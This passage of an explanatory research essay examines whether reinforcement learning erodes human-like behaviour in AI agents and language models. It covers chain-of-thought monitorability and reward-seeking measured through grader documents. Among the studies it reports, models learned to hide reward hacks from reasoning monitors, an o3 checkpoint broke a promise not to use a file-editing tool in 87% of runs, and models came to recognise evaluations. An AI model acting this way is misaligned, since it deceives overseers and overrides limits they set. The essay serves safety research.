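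NVIDIA's ProRL, from May 2025, kept the penalty for moving away from the starting model while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps. Its developers reasoned that the starting model already wrote coherent solutions, so staying near it would keep training stable. Over time the penalty came to dominate the updates and progress slowed, so they periodically made a recent copy of the model the new reference. The final model's reasoning overlapped less with existing text than the starting model's had. The developers counted this as a success because it suggested new ways of solving problems, but it is a sign of drift for anyone trying to preserve human-like reasoning.

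Neither approach keeps the model near human text in the end. Cornelisse and colleagues' driving penalty, by contrast, had a fixed reference and a coefficient 75 times DeepSeek's, for task rewards of similar size. That ratio is only a rough guide, because penalties add up differently over a drive and over a written answer. Still, these recipes for reasoning models never used a strong, fixed anchor, so the models' drift isn't good evidence that anchors fail under long training. Zhao and colleagues ran the clearest test of a stronger penalty, on a model thousands of times smaller than DeepSeek's.

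### How much of the change comes from pretraining

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes readable reasoning as an opportunity for oversight, because people or other models can check it for signs of misbehaviour, but a fragile one. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make this kind of oversight possible are now weakening.

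OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, published in December 2025, found no meaningful loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale then used for leading models. Such a loss was an obvious concern because reinforcement learning rewards answers regardless of how the model reaches them. The paper also found that longer reasoning tended to be easier to monitor.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues at OpenAI used two indirect measures to separate the effects of the training stages. The first is how well a model solves problems without writing reasoning. The second, controllability, is how well it can change its written reasoning on request. They found that better pretraining and some architecture changes help models solve problems without written reasoning, and that reinforcement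 learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability.

They measured pretraining quality by perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. As perplexity falls, the model can do more of its work internally. Its written reasoning might still be good English but omit the step that decided the answer. People also leave out the working when they can do a sum in their head, so this isn't necessarily a loss of human-like behaviour, but it gives a monitor less to read.

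This change begins while the model is still learning to predict text, so it doesn't come from the task reward. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning. This is a correlation, and models with lower perplexity tend to differ in other ways too. Architecture matters separately. The post cites reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly before producing each token.

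The evidence on controllability is less consistent. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. The leading models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Their reasoning often included statements that they were breaking the instruction, but they continued to break it.

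Larger models were somewhat better at following instructions about their style, but longer reasoning made compliance worse. During reinforcement learning on mathematics, the compliance of OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, fell by more than a factor of ten. The habit seems to have faded because the reward covered only mathematics and did not reinforce it.

People can easily write notes in lowercase when asked, so the trained model became less human-like in this respect. OpenAI still considers low controllability good for safety, because a model that can't reshape its reasoning on request may also be unable to disguise it from a monitor.

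The November study's finding that reinforcement learning can increase controllability seems to contradict the result for OLMo-3. Both could be true if the effect depends on what the training rewards. Mathematics problems give a model no practice in following instructions about style, but a broader set of tasks might, and text from other models could contain examples of reasoning that follows such instructions. This explanation is a guess, but differences between companies fit it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any newer model, and that even Google's weaker models control theirs better than OpenAI's do.

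### When the reward depends on the reasoning

DeepSeek's language reward shows that developers can make the wording of a model's reasoning readable again by rewarding readability. Rewards that respond to the content of the reasoning are riskier. Cheng quotes a small experiment from the safety documentation for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, in which training put direct pressure on the model's written thoughts. Signs of reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring) rose by 26% in the model's solutions, while words associated with hacking became 61% rarer. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

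In a comparable run that rewarded only the answer, without access to the thoughts, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. So the reasoning became less candid because of pressure on the reasoning itself, not because of ordinary reward for the answer. The model could write fluent English throughout and still reveal less about what it was doing. DeepSeek's reward carries less of this risk because it scores an admission and an evasion equally if both are in the target language.

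Small amounts of such pressure may have little effect. OpenAI accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during reinforcement learning and found no clear reduction in monitorability, although it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects enough such pressure to make reasoning harder to monitor and tries to avoid applying any.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward that acts on the reasoning without using a monitor's verdict. It favours reasoning that is informative about the model's own answer, as measured by mutual information, the average of

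ln[p(answer | question, reasoning) / p(answer | question)]

Suppose an answer has a probability of 25% given the question alone and 90% given the question and the reasoning. That example contributes ln(0.9/0.25), or about 1.28. If the probability was already 90% without the reasoning, raising it to 100% would contribute only about 0.11. The measure is therefore higher when the reasoning adds information about the answer beyond what is in the question.

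They and their co-authors tried this objective on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor because of earlier training. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had learned to hide things from a monitor, and the third had trained on synthetic documents. Monitoring improved in all three. The objective also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning hadn't deteriorated.

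Mutual information doesn't by itself guarantee reasoning that people can read, because a private code could be just as informative as plain English. The improvement in monitoring suggests that the models hadn't developed such a code in these tests. Over a much longer training run, developers might still need a fixed reference policy or a separate reward for readable language to prevent one.

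## What dilution means for more capable agents

A model that reasons in a private code is using a strategy that no person would use. As agents get better at finding such strategies, human habits will more often keep them from a higher reward. If so, human-like behaviour will be least likely to last in the most capable agents.

### How capability turns a habit into a cost

Suppose the best human-like way of playing a game scores 100. The game also allows a vast number of other strategies, whose scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 15. An agent that tries 100 of them will typically find one that scores about 88, so it does better by playing like a person. After 10,000 tries, the best one typically scores about 108, and after a million, about 123.

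Playing in the human style now means giving up 8 points in the second case and 23 in the third, although neither the style nor the game has changed. The style always meant giving up points, but the weaker agent behaved as if it didn't, because it hadn't found anything better.

An extra reward of 10 for playing like a person would preserve that style in the second case but not in the third. A KL penalty with a fixed coefficient also does less to preserve it as the gap grows.

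Something similar seems to happen in the written reasoning of language models. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied models that learn from answers a program can check. Odd and apparently nonsensical language appeared specifically when the models trained on new kinds of reasoning, which nobody could elicit from the starting model. Their writing became less human-like when they needed skills beyond those learned from human text.

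Koller also proves that developers can't limit this drift without limiting the expected reward. The proof doesn't establish how large this trade-off is, and DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language lowered R1's performance only slightly.

### Reasons to doubt the argument

A neutral trait doesn't lower an agent's score, however capable the agent becomes. But few traits are exactly neutral, and longer training can reveal smaller effects on the score. Suppose scores vary between games with a standard deviation of half the average. If a habit lowers the average score by 10%, a researcher would need about 200 games with the habit and 200 without it for the difference to reach two standard errors. Detecting a 1% reduction would take 20,000 games of each kind, and a 0.1% reduction would take 2 million. Reinforcement learning works from the same noisy scores, although it doesn't run tests like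 this, so a habit that lowers the average score by 0.1% is effectively neutral in a short training run but may not be in a long one.

The argument also assumes that agents can still earn more reward. That is less true of tasks with a maximum reward, such as Cornelisse and colleagues' driving task, so human habits should be more likely to survive further training there than in games with an open-ended score.

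More capable language models might supply better shaping rewards. A judge that saw the whole game, rather than only its messages, could recognise that standing next to a hallucinated monster isn't the same as finding the Oracle. Larger versions of Llama 2 made some of *Motif*'s agents more successful. However, a judge can get better at recognising progress without becoming more human-like, as Collins and colleagues found with GPT-5's estimates for board games. The agent also gets better at finding the judge's mistakes, and nobody has measured whether it improves faster than the judge does.

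Human-like behaviour is most likely to survive in tasks that involve people, because following a convention that a partner relies on raises the agent's score. But this applies only to habits that affect how well the agent works with people. Diplodocus won its Diplomacy tournament by predicting human players and departing from their habits when that helped. A more capable agent should be better at telling which human expectations affect its score, so it could meet those and ignore the others.

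### What agents come to aim at

An agent might also keep a human habit only because it has worked out that the habit scores well. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes such reward-seeking, where a model reasons about what would earn high reward and acts on the answer, from reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in the reward. The agent that hallucinated its way to the Oracle was hacking the reward, but it had no concept of reward. A coding model that considers cheating but decides against it because the scoring program would probably detect the cheating is seeking reward without hacking it.

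The well-behaved coding model is harder to identify because it does what its developers want as long as doing so scores well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two motives by changing what a model had learned about its grader, the automated process that scores its output. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on invented articles, memos and transcripts describing a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies the same tasks without mentioning anyone's preferences.

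Let R(G_f, D_¬f) be how often the model uses style f when the grader prefers f and the other party doesn't. The measure is

R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

A positive result means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The two preferences must conflict because a model that learns only that graders like a style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for the users' sake. Højmark and colleagues had seen this happen in earlier trials. They used fine-tuning because a capable model may recognise a test if its prompt states the grader's preference. In one such case, a model followed the users' preference, reasoning that graders would reward it for doing so.

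To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure mostly identified the party each version was trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to how that version was trained, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

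They then tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding styles and every pairing of grader, users, leadership and a fictional EU law. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader. Results changed comparatively little for pairings without the grader, which suggests that the later checkpoints weren't simply absorbing the documents better. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python problems and on a test about keeping promises, but mixed on two of the other main sets.

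The promise test is the most relevant to human restraint. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but then can't finish its task without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty, and the other set swapped the two goals.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty | Gap in log-odds |
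|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Before any fine-tuning on documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise in close to 87% of runs. Documents about a task-minded grader left that rate roughly unchanged, but documents about an honest grader made the model keep its word. A test on a model trained this way could therefore show scrupulous honesty that depends entirely on what the model has learned about its grader. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task that tempted the model to falsify a report.

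The coding styles are neutral traits, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, and a reward-seeking model can change them as soon as it learns that the grader prefers the alternative. Neutral human habits would then last only while the model expects them not to affect its score.

This also applies to agents trained on a language model's judgments, because the language model is a grader. Unlike *Motif*'s agents, a language-model agent could know this. If it learned to model its judge, it might act like a person only where it expected to be graded.

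### The attempt to repeat the result with Olmo 3

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (4 December 2026), vigji reported trying to reproduce the finding with Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and not finding the effect. The work was a project for a training course, but vigji released the code, documents and test outputs, so others can check it.

Højmark and colleagues followed a large o3 training run through four checkpoints, while vigji compared the published versions of Olmo from before and after reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues updated all of the model's weights when they taught it about graders, whereas vigji trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Olmo had also gone through supervised fine-tuning and training on preferences between answers before its reinforcement learning, but the o3 run had no safety training.

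Any of these differences could explain the result. The simplest explanation is that Olmo's reinforcement learning wasn't long or varied enough to make tracking the grader useful. Another is that the tasks didn't elicit information from the documents, a problem Højmark and colleagues found in some of their own settings.

Their tests on other models suggest that the effect varies widely. On one coding style, the original gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader by 33 percentage points, and a version that other researchers had trained to hack rewards favoured it by 86. For Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese model, the equivalent figures were 2 and 15. Training on reward hacking therefore increased reward-seeking in both models, but Kimi K2.5 showed almost none after its ordinary training. The o3 result is good evidence that heavy reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but not that it always will.

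### Why varied training may favour general strategies

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies how training pressures make a trait more or less common. They tested it across several models and reinforcement learning setups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

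A small extension of the softmax model, separate from van der Weij and colleagues' framework, shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose an agent divides its training equally among N kinds of environment. In each one, it can fail and earn 0, or earn 1 by using either a local strategy that works only there or a general strategy that works everywhere. Each local strategy has its own logit, a, but the general strategy has a single logit, g, which training in every environment updates.

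As before, the push on each action is its probability times its advantage, and the two strategies have the same advantage. A local strategy gets a push in only one environment out of N, so on average

(change in a) / (change in g) = e^(a − g) / N

This implies that e^−a − (e^−g)/N stays constant during training. At least one of the two logits must rise without limit, as in the corridor example. If the constant is positive, the local strategy's logit, a, can't rise without limit, so g must, and the general strategy takes over. The constant is positive when N is larger than the initial ratio of the local strategy's probability to the general strategy's.

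If the general strategy starts out a hundred times rarer than each local one, it eventually takes over when there are more than a hundred kinds of environment. With fifty kinds, the local strategies win. The total number of updates is the same in both cases, but with more kinds of environment, each local strategy gets a smaller share of the updates, while the general strategy benefits from every update.

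*Physics of RL* describes a toy model with the same kind of boundary. When reward-seeking reasoning is rarer at the start, a wider variety of environments can still make it dominate. The boundary between the two outcomes is nearly straight when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. One reader's comment on the paper points out its main assumption, that an update in one environment strengthens the strategy in the others. If a network learned a separate version of the general strategy for each environment, the strategy would lose its advantage.

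According to the same comment, some strategies improve faster than others. Reasoning about reward might be ineffective at first but lead a model to discover good tactics, so its later advantage could be larger than early results suggest.

Training in varied environments favours strategies that apply in all of them, though, and both seeking reward and behaving like a conscientious person do. If the two earned the same reward everywhere, training would tend to favour whichever was more common at the start, which could well be conscientious behaviour for a model trained on human writing. Reward-seeking becomes more common when training includes environments where acting conscientiously earns less reward, like the one with the promise and the file-editing tool.

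### Selecting a character or building something else

Whether human-like behaviour survives as a general strategy depends partly on what training does to a language model. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional machines. Later training then mostly selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. On this view, human-like behaviour should be fairly durable, because further training adjusts the character rather than replacing it.

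Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from odd side effects of training. Models that learn to write insecure code also start expressing a wish to harm people, although nothing in the code mentions it. Marks and colleagues explain that malicious characters are among those who might write such code unasked, so the training makes these characters more likely. The same examples don't have this effect if the prompt asks for insecure code. There is also evidence from inside GPT-4o, where a feature that strongly controls the side effect also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

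Marks and colleagues give two reasons why later training might work this way. It may mainly draw out abilities the model already has, and reusing a ready-made character may be the simplest way to fit the new data. The evidence for the first is mixed. In one study they cite, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining, but in another, small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire new abilities.

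Some people who work on AI assistants are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the assistant character explains. They expect that much more later training would give a model more opportunity to develop goal-directed behaviour that doesn't belong to any character. Their impression, which isn't based on measurement, is that explaining behaviour through the character didn't become less useful during 2025, when companies substantially expanded such training.

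One of their experiments shows how hard the boundary is to draw. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promised it a pleasant task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails. The message stopped before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, even though it was writing as the user, not the assistant. Across variants of the test, the pretrained version typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. So later training had also affected how the model continued the user's text.

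The opposing view is that heavy reinforcement learning creates something that isn't a human character. *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* argues that rewarding outcomes strengthens whatever reasoning achieves them, so a character's kindness or honesty would survive only if it helped. Reinforcement learning can produce capable agents without any character to start from. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that networks that began with random weights reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without seeing a human game. *Motif*'s agents also learned from scratch, so the persona argument gives no reason to expect their human-like habits to last.

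The o3 results fit the opposing view better, but they don't refute the persona model. Human writing describes many people who care mainly about how their work will be graded, such as students who study only what will be on the exam. The late checkpoint could have been playing someone like that. If it was, other traits of such people should also have become more common, including in settings with nothing to grade, and checking for them would be a useful test.

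*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* combines the two positions. It predicts how likely a pattern of thought is from how much the pattern causes itself to be selected and how likely it was beforehand. Suppose a human-like character starts out 10,000 times as likely as a reward-seeking one, and each round of training multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by 1.01. The two become equally likely after about 930 rounds. If the human-like character starts out 100 million times as likely, this takes only about 1,850 rounds. Ordinary policy-gradient training can take much longer, but in either case the head start only delays the shift to reward-seeking. If both characters earned the same reward, the multiplier would be 1 and the human-like character would keep its lead.

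The answer to Marks and colleagues' question about scale therefore depends on what the extra training rewards. More training will probably displace a human-like character if it uses tasks where a helpful person would score badly, but it needn't if it uses conversations that such a person could handle well.

### Human faults and human restraint

Some of the human-like behaviour that would disappear is unwelcome. Marks and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Habits like these probably come from human writing, and they interfere with the task, so more training on the task should reduce them.

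Training that rewards finishing a task should also weaken restraint that gets in the way. In the promise test, keeping its word prevents the model from finishing, just as panic does in a game. A reward for finishing discourages both, even though panic is a fault and keeping a promise is a virtue. Developers who see a model become calmer and more reliable with training therefore can't conclude that it has kept its scruples.

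Inoculation prompting, the technique behind the insecure-code result, can sometimes change what training teaches by telling the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable in this case. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which makes the child a better actor, not a bully. Developers could likewise tell a game-playing language model that attacking the pet is a normal part of the exercise. According to Højmark and colleagues, the technique helps only partly and can still have unwanted effects elsewhere.

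A safety property is more secure when it doesn't depend on the model's style, for example because designers have removed a forbidden tool. If an agent needs the tool for legitimate work, designers can make restraint part of the task reward. In the discussion of *Selective learning*, a commenter objects that reinforcement learning can reward the means as well as the outcome. A reply suggests scoring the whole reasoning trace against a statement of the developer's principles.

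That would make a trait that lowers reward raise it instead, but it risks teaching the model what to write in its reasoning. It also gives a reward-seeking model another grader to satisfy. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may change only what a model has learned about the rewards in that setting, not its tendency to follow them.

### Why an early evaluation may not hold

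Suppose evaluators watch an agent for 300 games and never see it attack its pet. The true rate could still be as high as 1%, since an agent that attacks in 1% of games would go 300 games without attacking about 5% of the time. In the earlier softmax example, an action that started at 1% eventually became the majority choice, so an evaluation that was accurate when it was done could be wrong by the end of training.

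Repeating the same evaluation later helps less if the agent has learned to recognise tests. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, counted how often models wrote in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation. The rate was about 1% during pretraining, rose substantially with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply with preference training and rose again with reinforcement learning. Two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model differed only in that the later one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, and its rate was roughly double.

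Bharadwaj and Kirk build on earlier work by Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that models look safer than they are when they recognise that they are being tested. If a later checkpoint passes a test that an earlier one failed, the reason could therefore be that it has become better at recognising tests. The Olmo models that showed no increase in reward-seeking belong to the same family as those Bharadwaj and Kirk studied, so a model may learn to recognise evaluations without becoming more reward-seeking.

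The pressure may also continue after training. Brennan and colleagues point out that customers give the next job to the copy of an agent that completed the last one, while a platform may cut off a copy that breaks its rules. If customers notice finished work more often than broken rules, selection among deployed copies will favour the same behaviour as a reward for finishing. Less scrupulous copies or settings may then replace an agent that passed its evaluation on release.

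### What developers can monitor

The rate of a human-like habit, the obvious thing to track, changes little until late. In the softmax example, halfway to the point where the alternative takes over, the habit has fallen only from 99% to 98%. That drop would look like noise on a chart, even though the odds of the alternative have doubled. About 2,000 games at each checkpoint are enough to distinguish the two rates fairly reliably.

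Developers can get an earlier warning by measuring how much the habit lowers the agent's score. They can take a checkpoint, force it to keep the habit in some games and drop it in others, and compare the scores. In the example, the difference was 0.2 from the first update, long before the behaviour changed. If the difference grows between checkpoints, the agent's new skills are increasing the loss from keeping the habit. The test works only for alternatives that someone has thought of, so it would have missed the hallucinated Oracle.

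Ordinary training logs contain a broader signal, the covariance between a trait and reward that the Price equation uses. Soubki and colleagues applied the equation to a model's internal features without needing to know what the features meant. Developers can't tell from a feature's initial correlation with reward how far it will move, but they could use the correlation to choose which features to examine before they have a name for the behaviour.

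The o3 researchers' test can track what a model aims for. The full version took 36 fine-tuned copies per checkpoint, but testing one style against one opposing party takes only two copies. Reading the model's reasoning takes less work but is less sensitive. In Højmark and colleagues' own tests for reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints both mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, while the experiments with documents found a large difference between the two checkpoints.

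Models are sometimes aware of graders without mentioning them. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of this awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, probes showed that the model represented easily hacked environments differently from others, and that this difference grew over training.

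Developers may be able to predict some changes before they train. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels ran preferred and rejected answers through Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and compared the resulting internal activity with directions representing different values. They predicted from the dataset alone how preference training would change the model's values, with a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 would be perfect. In reinforcement learning, the agent produces its own data during training, so developers have no complete dataset to inspect in advance. They could try the same comparison on the first few batches of scored games and repeat it as the agent finds new strategies.
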